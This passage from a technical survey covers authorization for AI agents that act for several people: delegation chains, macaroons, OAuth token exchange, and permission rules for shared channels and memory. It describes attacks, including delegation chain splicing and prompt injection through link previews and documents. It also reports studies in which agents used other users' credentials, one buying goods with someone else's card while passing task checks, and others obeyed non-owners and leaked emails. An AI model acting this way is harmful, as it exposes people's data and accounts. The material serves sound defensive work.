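so no agent in the chain can ever do more than P₀, the original grant. If P₀ covers reading the roadmap and the minutes, P₁ may cover the roadmap alone. It may not include the salaries, even if the subagent's own account could open them.

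One way to enforce this is to ask the authorization server at each hop. The server issues every new token, so it can compare the request with the token it received. RFC 8693 does not require that comparison. Schwenkschuster and colleagues require it for requests that cross a boundary, and give the example of a developer whose write and administrator rights are dropped from a grant for read-only access. This method keeps decisions in one place, and the server can take account of anything that has changed since the last hop. But every hop requires a call to the server, and the recipient has to trust the server's decision. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that a service should be able to verify from what it receives that no hop exceeded the permissions of the one before, and that token exchange does not make this possible over an arbitrary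 number of hops.

The alternative is to let each holder narrow its own token offline. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, do this with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can recover the key from the code.

Suppose the company's file service has a secret key K and wants to issue a macaroon with the identifier `plan-17`. It computes

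s₀ = HMAC(K, `plan-17`)

and gives the shared agent the identifier and s₀. The agent wants the scheduling subagent to see only the roadmap, so it adds a condition, called a caveat, and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, `document = roadmap`).

The subagent receives the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. Before it passes the macaroon to the supplier's agent, it adds a time limit:

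s₂ = HMAC(s₁, `time < Monday 18:00`).

The supplier's agent sends the file service the identifier, the two caveats and s₂. The file service, which holds K, recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂ in turn. If its s₂ matches the one it received and both caveats hold, it returns the roadmap.

To remove the time limit, the supplier's agent would have to present s₁, which it never received and cannot compute from s₂. But it can always add a caveat without anyone contacting the company. A request passes at hop *n* only if it satisfies caveats 1 to *n*, so it also satisfies caveats 1 to *n*−1. Therefore Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ whatever the new caveat contains.

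Macaroons work well across company boundaries as long as the service that issued them also checks them. The supplier's server can't check a macaroon that the company issued unless it has the key K, which would also let it create new macaroons. The caveats show what limits were added but not who added them. The basic form is also a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it within its limits.

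Biscuits, a later open-source design, replace the shared secret with pairs of keys. The issuer signs the first block of the token with its private key and includes a fresh public key in that block. The holder can use the matching private key to sign another block of restrictions, which contains a new public key for the next holder. The holder passes on the new private key and keeps the old one, so the recipient can add restrictions but not remove them. A service needs only the issuer's public key to verify every block. The supplier's server could therefore check a restriction that the company's subagent had added, without being able to issue Biscuits in the company's name. However, every service has to run an interpreter for the logic language used in Biscuits' rules. The keys for the added blocks are normally throwaway, so the token again does not identify its holders.

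Both designs guarantee only that authority does not grow. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a research system that combines macaroons with a method of choosing scopes by their meaning. They caution that this choice may depend on a model. If the model picks too broad a scope at the start, every later hop can narrow it correctly and still have too much access. Offline narrowing also makes a token harder to revoke, since the issuer may not know who holds it.

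Reece's individual draft from August 2026 sets out requirements for delegation between organisations and deliberately proposes no mechanism. A service should be able to check authority from a company with which it has no specific agreement, without contacting that company each time. It should also be able to confirm that no agent in the delegation chain has changed the principal's identity. According to the draft, no widely deployed mechanism meets all these requirements. Reece distinguishes the problem of obtaining an unfamiliar company's keys, which technology can solve, from that of knowing that the keys belong to the real company, which always takes an initial act of trust.

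### Limits for a group of subagents

A chain passes authority from one agent to the next, but an agent often divides its work among several subagents at once. Song and colleagues propose an optional group token with permission set G and, for each subagent, a member token with permission set Mᵢ. Each member's permissions must be a subset of the group's (Mᵢ ⊆ G).

They also limit the members' combined authority. This adds nothing for a plain list of permitted operations, because if every Mᵢ lies within G, so does their union. It matters when a permission can be used up. For example, if a group may query a database 100 times, three subagents with permission for 100 queries each would stay within the group's limit individually but could make 300 queries together. Song and colleagues therefore include a maximum number of accesses in the permissions and require the members' allowances to add up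 to no more than the group's.

In another mode, the leading agent does not need to know its subagents in advance. The authorization server issues a token whose subject is a task, together with a reference to the leading agent's public key. The leading agent later signs a credential for each subagent it selects, and the subagent presents the credential with the token. This saves calls to the authorization server, but a language model may choose who receives the authority when the server can no longer reject the choice. The June 2026 document is an individual draft labeled experimental.

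### What MCP and A2A specify

Agents often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to communicate with one another. MCP's first design had no authentication. By October 2025, according to South, the MCP community had settled on OAuth 2.1, a consolidated revision of OAuth 2.0, with a mandatory safeguard called PKCE. PKCE requires a client redeeming an authorization code to prove that it started the login, so an attacker who intercepts the code cannot use it.

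In November 2026, Zhou and Zhang described MCP's authorization rules and A2A as standardising coarse scopes and authentication between endpoints. A coarse scope can allow the shared agent to read files, but it cannot allow the agent to read the roadmap for this delivery plan while barring it from the salaries.

There is also a gap between the MCP server and the systems behind it. Ben's instruction might send the shared agent to an MCP server that gives access to the company's code repository. The agent's token is valid at the MCP server, but the server must then make its own request to the repository. South reported that MCP had not fully standardised this second step and that developers often wrote their own solutions.

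The easiest solution is for the MCP server to forward the agent's token to the repository. Kasselman and colleagues call this an anti-pattern because it increases the risk of theft and lets an attacker move from one service to the next. Another solution is to give the MCP server an account that can read all the code. Requests from Ben and Cara then reach the repository under the same account, and the repository depends on the MCP server to distinguish between them. In a non-binding informational draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the MCP server exchange the token for one addressed to the repository, or use identity chaining if the repository has a different authorization server. Either method can preserve Ben as the subject, but only if the repository's authorization server supports it.

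### Valid tokens with a false meaning

An attacker may be able to pass an authorization server's signature and expiry checks with tokens that do not belong together.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned February 2026 write-up for the IETF's OAuth mailing list, describes an attack that can make an agent appear to act for a user it has never worked for. The write-up credits two AI models with help in the analysis. In the attack, the attacker controls a shared agent that holds a valid token for a user, Ana, and obtains a valid credential for a payroll agent that has only ever worked for somebody else. The attacker submits Ana's token as the subject token and the payroll agent's credential as the actor token. RFC 8693 requires the server to validate each, but not to check that they come from the same task. The server may therefore issue a correctly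 signed token in which the payroll agent acts for Ana, with the shared agent as an earlier actor.

The write-up rates this as critical for systems that rely on the chain, which is more convincing in some cases than others. If the payroll agent willingly hands over its credential, the exchange looks much like ordinary delegation, and the real fault is that the server never checked whether the payroll agent was allowed to act for Ana. A `may_act` claim that lists the permitted agents would stop the exchange. If the attacker has stolen the credential, the token is false in a stronger sense, because it names an agent that took no part. The rule against using nested claims doesn't help in either case, because it still lets a service base its decision on the subject and the current actor, who here are Ana and the payroll agent.

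The write-up uses hypothetical scenarios, including a hospital and a software deployment system, and reports no tests against real authorization servers. There seem to be no published measurements of how many servers would accept mismatched tokens. The write-up does cite one real flaw, CVE-2025-55241, in Microsoft's login service Entra ID, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from. This shows that the general danger is real, but not that this particular attack works, because the flaw didn't involve a spliced chain.

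Identifiers can cause a similar mistake. A login service with many customers may have a user called `17` at each of them. Parecki and colleagues require the subject identifier (`sub`) to be unique only in combination with the issuer and, where the issuer serves several organisations, the organisation. A service that checks only `sub` can accept a valid grant and open the wrong person's account. A task group's token, as Song and colleagues define it, may list several subagents with different permissions, but they say only that a service "may" check that the subagent and the service belong to the same entry. Without that check, one subagent could use another's permissions.

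Other attacks use requests that should be refused even though the chain is accurate. Suppose Cara persuades the shared agent to summarise the salaries file, which the agent can read because Ana's work requires access to personnel files. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. Reece would allow an action only if the agent may perform that kind of action and the person behind the request is entitled to that particular resource. A service that checks only the first condition will show Cara the salaries. Giving the agent all of its principal's permissions avoids this problem, but then anyone who takes over the agent has all of that person's access.

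Even that depends on the agent having no other way to open the salary file. If the shared agent runs on a machine where Ana is still logged in, it can open the file through her session without presenting a delegation token.

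## Combining the permissions of several principals

A finance chief has an agent answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent uses the finance chief's permissions, so it can open the salary files and may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. South uses this case to show a limit of OAuth, which gives the agent no standard way to work out which permissions all the channel's members share.

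South's October 2025 finding that no popular protocol supports shared agents still appears to be true. An access token has a single subject field. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) treats a check on the channel's members as something companies must add to OAuth. Yang and colleagues report that agent systems have no native protocol for telling users apart, enforcing boundaries between them or resolving their conflicts. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies from 2022 to September 2026 and concludes that assistants often still attribute identity and authority as if they had one user. Vendors have their own rules, such as Claude Tag's separate accounts for channels, but a service that receives a request can't assume that any of them apply.

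### Four ways to calculate effective permissions

Effective permissions are what an agent may do in a given situation once the system has combined every relevant principal's permissions. Write R(*u*) for the set of resources that *u* may read. In the example of the delivery plan:

- R(Ana) = {salaries, budget, roadmap, minutes}
- R(Ben) = {budget, roadmap, code, minutes}
- R(Cara) = {roadmap, minutes}

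Suppose an administrator has also given the agent's own account access to everything the plan needs, which is every resource except the salaries. Cara asks for the plan, and all three people will read the answer.

| Rule | Calculation | The agent may read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's permissions | R(Cara) | Roadmap, minutes | The plan has no costs and no check against the code |
| Union | R(Ana) ∪ R(Ben) ∪ R(Cara) | All five resources | The plan is complete, but Cara could also obtain the salaries |
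| Intersection of everyone who sees the output | R(Ana) ∩ R(Ben) ∩ R(Cara) | Roadmap, minutes | The plan has no costs and no check against the code |
| Agent's own account | R(agent) | Budget, roadmap, code, minutes | The plan is complete, but it may show Cara the budget and details of the code |

The requester's permissions match the intersection here only because Cara, the requester, has the fewest rights. When Ana asks the agent to add the costs, the requester rule gives the agent access to the budget and the salaries, and Cara reads the reply, as in the finance chief's case.

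Using the agent's own account is reasonable if the administrator has deliberately shared the resources it can access with the channel. That decision can become outdated without anyone noticing, because adding a person to a chat channel takes one click and nobody has to review the agent's account.

The intersection rule prevents these disclosures but can leave the agent with very little to read. If each of *n* channel members may read a document with independent probability *p*, the agent may use it with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.8, the agent could use about 33% of documents in a five-person channel and 11% in a ten-person channel.

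Independence is unrealistic, however, because companies usually grant access by team or project, and people in a channel tend to belong to the same ones. If all five members get their access through the same group, they can open the same documents, and the probability stays at 0.8. It would be zero if each member lacked access to a different fifth of the documents. The figure of 0.33 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular channel. The member with the fewest rights often affects the intersection more than the number of members does. For example, the intersection would include the budget if Cara were not in the channel.

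An agent can recover some of what it loses by splitting its answer. It could post a plan based on the roadmap and minutes in the channel, send the costs to Ana and Ben, and report on the code to Ben alone. Each message would follow the intersection rule for its own readers. Only Ben would receive all three messages and be able to assemble the complete plan.

### A program with authority from two sources

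An agent with its own account can become a confused deputy, a problem Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Hardy's story comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output.

The University of Texas lecture *The Confused Deputy* explains how a compiler came to overwrite billing records. Ordinary users could not write to the billing file, but the compiler could because it recorded each user's computing time there. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler's permission let it overwrite the records. The compiler had authority from the user to write in the user's directory and from the system to update the bills, but nothing specified which authority each write was meant to use.

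The shared agent makes the same mistake if Cara asks it to "use the latest figures" and it opens the budget with its own account.

Hardy's remedy was capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user who had to supply a capability for the output file could not have supplied one for the billing file. Likewise, Cara could not give the agent a capability for the budget. However, she gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language instead of file references, and the model decides which files to open. The surrounding software would have to link each tool call to the person whose instruction led to it, which is difficult when three people have shaped the same plan.

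An agent can become a confused deputy without any malicious user. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested agents that keep several people's login details in one shared memory. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can enter and change. They separated three events: another person's credential reaches the model, the agent uses it, and that person's account changes. The probability of harm is the product

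Pr(exposure) × Pr(use, given exposure) × Pr(change, given use).

With 763 past logins in the shared memory, a search returned someone else's credential for 84.7 percent of the apps that tasks required, but agents rarely used these credentials. One model used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

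The researchers then built a deliberately risky case. They replaced the user's credential for one app with another person's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven models, including two from the GPT-6 family, used the wrong credential in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Depending on the model, the other person's account changed in 4 to 15 of those runs. One agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed every task-completion test.

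In paired runs where only the name differed, naming the credential's owner in the note cut misuse from 92 of 305 to 1. Much of the misuse returned when the note gave the wrong owner, so the name has to come from an authenticated source. So and colleagues treat naming as a second layer behind access control. That seems right, because a model that has the credential can still ignore the name, while access control can keep the model from receiving the credential at all.

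### Joint requests, several owners and overriding denials

Computer scientists worked on combining several principals' authority long before language models. Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic of statements such as "Ana says *s*", where *s* might be a request to read the salaries. They also defined compound principals. A joint principal, Ana ∧ Ben, makes a statement only when both people make it:

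(Ana ∧ Ben) says *s* if and only if Ana says *s* and Ben says *s*.

A joint principal has at least the permissions of each member. If the file service accepts a request for the salaries from Ana alone, it must also accept one from Ana and Ben together, because Ana is still asking. A service can also require a joint request for some actions, such as a purchase that both finance and engineering must approve. Joint principals therefore suit approvals, but they do not prevent disclosure in a channel, because they identify only who is asking, and other people may read the answer.

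The calculus also has quoting principals. "Agent | Cara says *s*" means that the agent says that Cara says *s*. This is the agent's claim, and the agent may have misunderstood Cara or obeyed an instruction hidden in a document. A service can give "agent | Cara" fewer rights than it gives Cara. The calculus has a separate construct for an agent to which Cara has delegated authority.

Quoting also works with joint principals:

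Agent | (Ana ∧ Ben) = (agent | Ana) ∧ (agent | Ben).

A service could therefore receive one request in which the agent claims that both people asked for it. An ordinary OAuth token has no standard way to express this.

Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, attached the rules to the data instead of the request. In their model, a label lists each owner of a piece of data and the readers that owner allows. When a program combines data, the result keeps every owner's rule, and only people on all the lists may read it. The complete delivery plan would have this label:

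| Owner | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Roadmap | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Finance | Budget | Ana, Ben |
| Engineering | Code | Ben |

Only Ben may read the result, although Cara asked for it. Each owner can relax its own rule but nobody else's. Finance could release the total cost to Cara, and engineering could release the delivery date to Ana and Cara without releasing the code. If both did so, all three people could read a plan that contained only the total cost and delivery date.

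The labels also cover a disclosure that people could easily miss. Suppose the agent checks the code, finds unfinished work and moves the delivery date by two weeks. The plan contains no code, but Cara can infer something about the code from the new date. The date therefore carries engineering's label until engineering releases it. This tracking is awkward with a language model because any document it has read might have influenced any sentence it writes. A cautious system would have to put every source's label on the whole answer.

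Policy languages combine decisions more directly. XACML, a standard from the industry body OASIS, includes a rule called deny-overrides, under which one "deny" defeats any number of "permits". This rule and the intersection rule can give opposite results. Suppose each person has a policy that returns "permit" for the resources they may read and "not applicable" for the rest. For the salaries, Ana's policy returns "permit" and the other two return "not applicable". No policy has returned "deny", so deny-overrides permits access, as the union would. To get the intersection, the company has to make each person's policy return "deny" whenever a permission is missing.

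Deny-overrides is better suited to limits that apply regardless of who asks. If company policy forbids sending code outside the company, the agent must leave the code out of its message to the supplier even if Ben, who may read the code, asks the agent to include it. Under the opposite rule, permit-overrides, Ben's permission would override the company's prohibition.

### How a permitted retrieval can lead to a forbidden answer

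Most systems check permissions when an agent retrieves data. Kolhe, who leads product strategy for agent security at the login company Okta, argues that they also need to check who will receive the output. The proposed system identifies the audience, works out which permissions all its members share, and issues the agent a credential limited to those permissions. The agent never fetches data that some members aren't allowed to see, such as salaries, so it doesn't have to filter that data out afterwards.

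Kolhe supports the argument with four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 in agent products, but not all of them fit it. In three, an attacker made the agent send data to an address the attacker controlled, for example hidden in a link that Slack fetched to create a preview. In the fourth, the attacker impersonated a user. A list of channel members would not have revealed any of these recipients. A complete check would have to treat every link, email and tool call as output with its own audience.

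The same applies when an agent passes information to another agent. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) makes authorization depend on the recipient as well as on how sensitive a value is. Permission for one recipient to see a value does not extend to the next agent in the network. Each value is either allowed or sanitized. Under such a rule, the supplier's agent could receive the part numbers and dates with the prices removed.

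Memory makes it harder to identify the relevant permissions, because an agent may learn a fact in one conversation and use it in another weeks later. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes recording who was present when the agent learned each fact. If Aud(*m*) is that audience and V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, the agent may use item *m* only when

V ⊆ Aud(*m*).

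Suppose Ana tells the agent in a private chat that the company may replace the supplier. The audience of that fact is {Ana}, so the agent cannot use it in the channel. A fact that the agent learned in the channel has the audience {Ana, Ben, Cara}, so the agent can use it in a later private chat with Ben. If the system can't establish who is present, it uses only public items.

The software applies this rule before it calls the model. Liu argues that filtering the answer is too late because the model has already received the forbidden fact. Testing the answer may also miss the problem, since a model can give an acceptable answer after receiving something it should not have had.

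Summaries are difficult to check because they may mix facts meant for different audiences. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), the agent shows mixed summaries in its knowledge graph, a store of linked facts about people and things, only to its owner because it cannot check each fact separately. The paper adds a rule for summaries that record their sources. If such a summary can't be divided, only people allowed to see all of its sources may see it. For example, if the agent combines a chat between Ana and Ben with one between Ben and Cara, only Ben may see the result.

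Liu tested the extended system on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. None of the 200,000 contexts it assembled for a model contained a forbidden item, whereas 82 percent of those assembled by ordinary relevance-based retrieval did. The absence of forbidden items is unsurprising, because the software excludes them by rule and the test assumes that it has an accurate record of who is present. The system's top five results also included more of the facts that the audience was entitled to, with recall 0.30 higher than ordinary retrieval, because forbidden facts no longer took up places.

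The audience rule makes the agent withhold some harmless facts. If Ben and Cara each told the agent the same thing in separate chats, the agent is not allowed to mention it when they are together, although both know it. The rule also assumes a personal agent with a single owner who may see everything, and a company's shared agent has no obvious equivalent of that owner.

Simpler measures stop the most direct leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments called MemLeak, in which searches of a shared memory returned other users' entries. Dividing the memory by user, filtering it by recorded owner, and checking who owns the returned entries each prevented this. All three measures assume that each entry belongs to one user, so they can't represent a fact shared by Ana and Ben but not Cara.

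None of these rules prevents an agent from drawing a forbidden conclusion from permitted documents. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people in a channel, and both may read the budget and the minutes. The budget shows that monthly staff costs rose by €7,000 in May, and the minutes record that one engineer joined that month. If Ben asks why costs rose, the agent can tell him roughly what the new engineer earns, even though he isn't allowed to read the salaries. Both retrievals satisfy the intersection rule, and the combined label allows Ben to read the answer. Ben could have worked this out himself, but an agent that searches hundreds of documents makes such inferences much easier.

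*GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents can handle requests of this kind. It contains 91 long conversations in medical, office, educational and household settings, with an average of 13 principals each. At 2,218 points, the researchers asked a question on behalf of an authenticated person. The agent received the relevant policy and had to either answer fully, hide some details, refuse or treat the information as deleted. In the medical setting, access failures often involved indirect inference. With GPT-5.4, how well the agent protected information depended on how it used its memory.

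| How GPT-5.4 used its memory | Medical: correct answers to authorised requests | Medical: access violations | Office: correct answers to authorised requests | Office: access violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Retrieved relevant passages | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Retrieved passages along with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |

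Adding access rules to retrieval reduced violations in both settings, but in the medical setting it also made the agent answer far fewer legitimate questions. Even in the best of these office results, the agent mishandled one in five requests that it should have restricted. Newer models may do better, but these systems still left the final decision to a model, whereas Liu's software excluded forbidden items before the model saw them.

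### Who may give the agent orders

Permission to see data is separate from permission to give the agent orders. Cara's permission to read the roadmap does not entitle her to have the agent change it. Ana may be entitled to order a cost check that requires documents she can't open herself.

Agents often fail to make this distinction. Shapira and colleagues had non-owners ask agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, disclosed 124 email records and refused only openly suspicious tasks. One agent refused to arrange a meeting for a stranger but revealed the private email address of the person the stranger wanted to meet.

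The intersection rule works badly for deciding who may order an action. If Ben may merge code and Ana may approve spending, the intersection of their permissions contains neither action, so the agent could do neither for them. A company would do better to list who may order each kind of action and to require joint approval for a few serious ones. Before posting an answer, the agent would then check whether the person may order the action and whether everyone in the channel may see the result.

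People who are entitled to instruct the agent may still disagree. Suppose Ana tells the agent to choose a cheaper delivery that arrives late, and Ben tells it to keep the original date. The agent could follow the more senior person, the latest message or whoever is responsible for the matter in dispute. It could also stop and ask. OAuth scopes do not resolve the disagreement, because both people may have granted the agent permission to place the order.

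Yang and colleagues tested the seniority rule. They gave each simulated employee an authority level and measured how accurately models carried out the instructions that should prevail. When the instructions conflicted, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94.2 to 91.2 percent for GLM-5.3, an open model from China.

The researchers also separated authority from job titles. For example, they gave an intern the highest level of authority and explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 percentage points, which suggests that it partly relied on the titles.

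Removing the overruled instructions before the model sees them raised the accuracy of one small model, GPT-4o mini, by 15.3 points, but another, Qwen3-30B, appeared to get worse. Yang and colleagues explain that an overruled request may contain information the task still needs. If Ben's message is removed, for example, the agent may never learn why the delivery date matters.

In a further test, models guarded confidential information such as a salary database while several people asked about it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for helping. Its privacy score started at 99.7 in the first round and declined over ten rounds of conversation.

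Models responded differently to the presence of other people. GPT-5.2 revealed protected details in 32 percent of conversations when it was alone with an attacker and in none when legitimate users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell three times as much over a conversation when other people were present as when it was alone with the attacker. A company therefore cannot infer how a model will behave in a shared channel from tests with one user.

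Tracking who wants what is a large part of the difficulty. When Yang and colleagues let one organiser speak for all the participants in a scheduling task, without changing anyone's constraints, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across the four models tested.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating their seniority rule as a recommendation, and suggest basing authority on explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent. For the delivery plan, responsibility for the matter in dispute seems a better guide than rank. Ana should decide whether the company pays more, and Ben whether the code will be ready. If the price depends on the date, neither decision settles the dispute, and the agent should ask them to agree before it orders anything.

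### Adding agents to existing permission systems

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a way to add agents to a company's existing permission rules. Its framework represents permissions as relationships in a graph. For example, if Ben is a viewer of a folder that contains a document, he may view the document. The framework uses OpenFGA, an open-source permission engine modelled on Google's Zanzibar system, and adds agents, sessions and scopes to the graph. A scope here is an organisational area, such as a department or project, rather than a label in an OAuth token.

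Principals can delegate full authority to an agent or limit it to certain actions or resources. A delegation can also depend on conditions, expire at a set time, limit the number of further delegations or require approval from several people. An agent's envelope is the set of resources it may use. A resource falls inside the envelope only if a permitted user has delegated authority to the agent, the agent has an active session in the right scope, and the delegation covers the resource.

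The central operation, called an overlay, leaves the existing rules for people unchanged and adds a separate route for agents. For a permission *r* on an object *o*, the new set of permitted parties is

Permittedᵣ(*o*) = Humansᵣ(*o*) ∪ [InScope(*o*) ∩ Delegatedᵣ(*o*)].

Humansᵣ(*o*) contains the people who already had the permission. InScope(*o*) contains the agents with an active session in the object's scope or in a scope that includes it. Delegatedᵣ(*o*) contains the agents with a valid chain of delegations from a person who has the permission. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under certain conditions on the existing rules, the overlay changes no human's access. They also prove that whenever the system authorises an agent, the agent has a session in a suitable scope and a valid chain of delegations from at least one person who has the permission.

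The words "at least one person" in the theorem matter for a shared agent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all delegate their viewing rights to the agent, and all five resources belong to the same scope. Ana's delegation gives the agent access to the salaries and Ben's gives it access to the code, so the agent has the union of their permissions. When Cara asks for the salaries, the system checks whether the agent may view them, finds the chain from Ana and allows the request. Cara sees salaries she couldn't view herself, and this doesn't violate the theorem. The company could avoid this by running a separate agent for each person, but it would then no longer have a shared agent.

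Requiring several people to approve a delegation doesn't control who reads the answer either. Ibrahim and Li allow an outside check to confirm, for example, that two of three managers have approved a delegation before the system adds it to the graph, but this check only controls how the agent obtains its authority. A channel must also satisfy the condition that, for every person *v* who can see the answer, *v* ∈ Humansᵣ(*o*).

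The framework limits the harm a malicious document can cause. In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, a document contains instructions for an agent to publish the contents of a code repository. The agent has been delegated permission only to read documents, so the system refuses the attempt. This protection works only if every action goes through the permission check.

Ibrahim and Li measured the time and memory their overlay adds, using synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They compared the original rules with the extended ones, running 1,000 operations in each test. A fifth of the operations on the extended rules added new delegations and sessions. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median time for a check rose from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The average more than doubled because a minority of checks became much slower. The extended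 rules used at most 20 percent more memory in any test. Ibrahim and Li did not measure whether agents could still complete their work or how often an answer reached the wrong person.

These timings suggest that calculating an intersection is fast enough to be practical. Checking ten channel members one after another at about 7 milliseconds each would take roughly 70 milliseconds per document, and the company could run the checks in parallel.

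Collecting accurate permissions in one place is harder. Ibrahim and Li translate the rules of a document store and a code host into a common model, and assume one central trust domain that all the agents can reach. Kolhe points out that wrong permission records produce a wrong intersection. The company could bring its own five resources into such a model, but the supplier keeps its own users and rules. When the plan goes to the supplier's agent, the company can't calculate an intersection for the supplier's readers, because it doesn't know who will read the plan.

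## Changing permissions while a task runs

The rules for combining permissions assume that somebody already knows which resources the delivery plan needs. The shared agent often finds that out only as it works, so its permissions may have to change during the task.

### Several routes to the same plan

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent partly because the agent chooses its own steps, and different steps need different permissions. Suppose it can calculate the delivery schedule on the company's own server or send the roadmap to a hosted scheduling service, with equally good results. The first option requires only permission to read the roadmap, while the second also requires permission to send it outside the company.

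Zhou and Zhang describe this as a choice among plans. Write Π for the set of plans that would achieve the goal well enough, A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires, and G for the permissions the agent already has. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G,

and propose a change to its grant, a more modest result or a clarifying question only if it finds none. A system that trims a plan's permissions to the exact minimum can still grant too much, because it doesn't consider whether a less intrusive plan would do. Every permission for the hosted service may be indispensable to that plan, although the task needs none of them.

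When nothing makes them consider permissions, agents often pick an over-privileged tool even though one with fewer privileges would suffice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30 percent of cases. Because most systems enforce privilege only when the agent acts, the paper proposes that agents weigh privilege while they plan.

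Even a fixed plan may have no single smallest set of permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found that a program can call 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations under more than one chain of scopes. Their software gives each scope a weight equal to the number of operations it allows, then picks the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether that combination is unique. If two combinations tie, choosing between them is a policy decision, such as whether the company would rather expose its calendars or its contacts.

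Zhou and Zhang's distinction between influence and authority applies to anything the agent reads during a task. If the company allows the agent to send the finished plan to the supplier's depot manager, the agent can take the manager's address from a trusted directory, but a line in the minutes such as "copy the haulage firm" does not authorise it to add a recipient. Zhou and Zhang propose that systems record which decisions each source may settle. A company can also authorise some adaptation in advance, for instance by letting the agent carry out whatever is on a manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions.

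### One request for more access

Suppose the agent starts with a token for the roadmap and the minutes, and Ana asks it to add the cost of the parts. Existing standards could handle the request like this:

1. The agent program asks the budget service for the parts total. The service refuses with a standard OAuth error, `insufficient_scope`.
2. The program asks the authorization server for access to that one figure. It names Ana as the person to ask, because she requested the costs.
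3. The authorization server asks a policy engine, a program that evaluates the company's rules, whether Ana may approve this release. The company's rule is that finance decides whether its figures may go to a channel that includes a contractor, so the engine answers yes.
4. The server sends a prompt to Ana's phone. She sees which figure the agent wants and who will read it, confirms her identity and approves.
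5. The server issues a token that works only at the budget service, only for the parts total and only for ten minutes.
6. The program repeats its call and the agent posts the total in the channel.

According to *Incomparable Minima*, the Model Context Protocol recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them.

The request in step 2 needs more detail than a scope can carry, since `budget:read` would open the whole budget. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in May 2023, let a client describe the access it wants in a structured form:

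```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "company_budget",
      "locations": ["https://budget.company.example"],
      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "delivery-plan/parts-total",
      "release_to": "planning-channel"
    }
  ]
}
```

The server interprets the other fields according to the `type`. Whoever defines a type can add fields to it, and the company has added `release_to` here. Without it, Ana's approval would cover reading the figure but not showing it to Cara.

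Step 3 can use AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification for querying a policy engine. The server sends a subject, an action, a resource and any relevant context, and the engine returns yes or no. Step 4 uses Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which lets a program request a person's approval on a separate device. The agent program never handles Ana's login details, and it can wait for her answer without a browser window.

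The budget service might also refuse because Ana last logged in yesterday, or used only a password. The step-up challenge in RFC 9470, from September 2023, lets the service require a more recent or stronger login. People also call a request for wider permissions "step-up", but a stronger login does not widen what the agent may do.

Once Ana has approved the new permission, the company may want a single record of everything she has allowed the agent to do. Grant management, an OpenID Foundation draft, gives her grant an identifier. The agent can then ask the server to merge the new permission into that grant or replace the old permissions with it, and can look up what the grant contains.

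| Mechanism | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | A structured description of the access requested | What each field means, and whether one request is broader than another |
| Step-up challenge | A demand for a stronger or more recent login | Whether the person logging in is the right one to ask |
| CIBA | A request for one named person's approval on a separate device | Whom to name, and what to do when two people must agree |
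| AuthZEN | The question to a policy engine and its answer | The rules that produce the answer |
| Grant management | Creating, reading and changing one user's grant to one client | How several people's grants combine |

None of these mechanisms determines which of several principals must approve. The choice was easy here because Ana asked for the costs and also heads finance. If a later delivery date would also raise the price, the company might require approval from both Ana and Ben. A CIBA request identifies one user, so the company would have to send two requests and write its own software to withhold the token until both people had agreed. CIBA also doesn't stop an agent from asking Ben after Ana has refused the same request. The company has to set its own rules so that the server rejects Ben as an approver of finance's figures.

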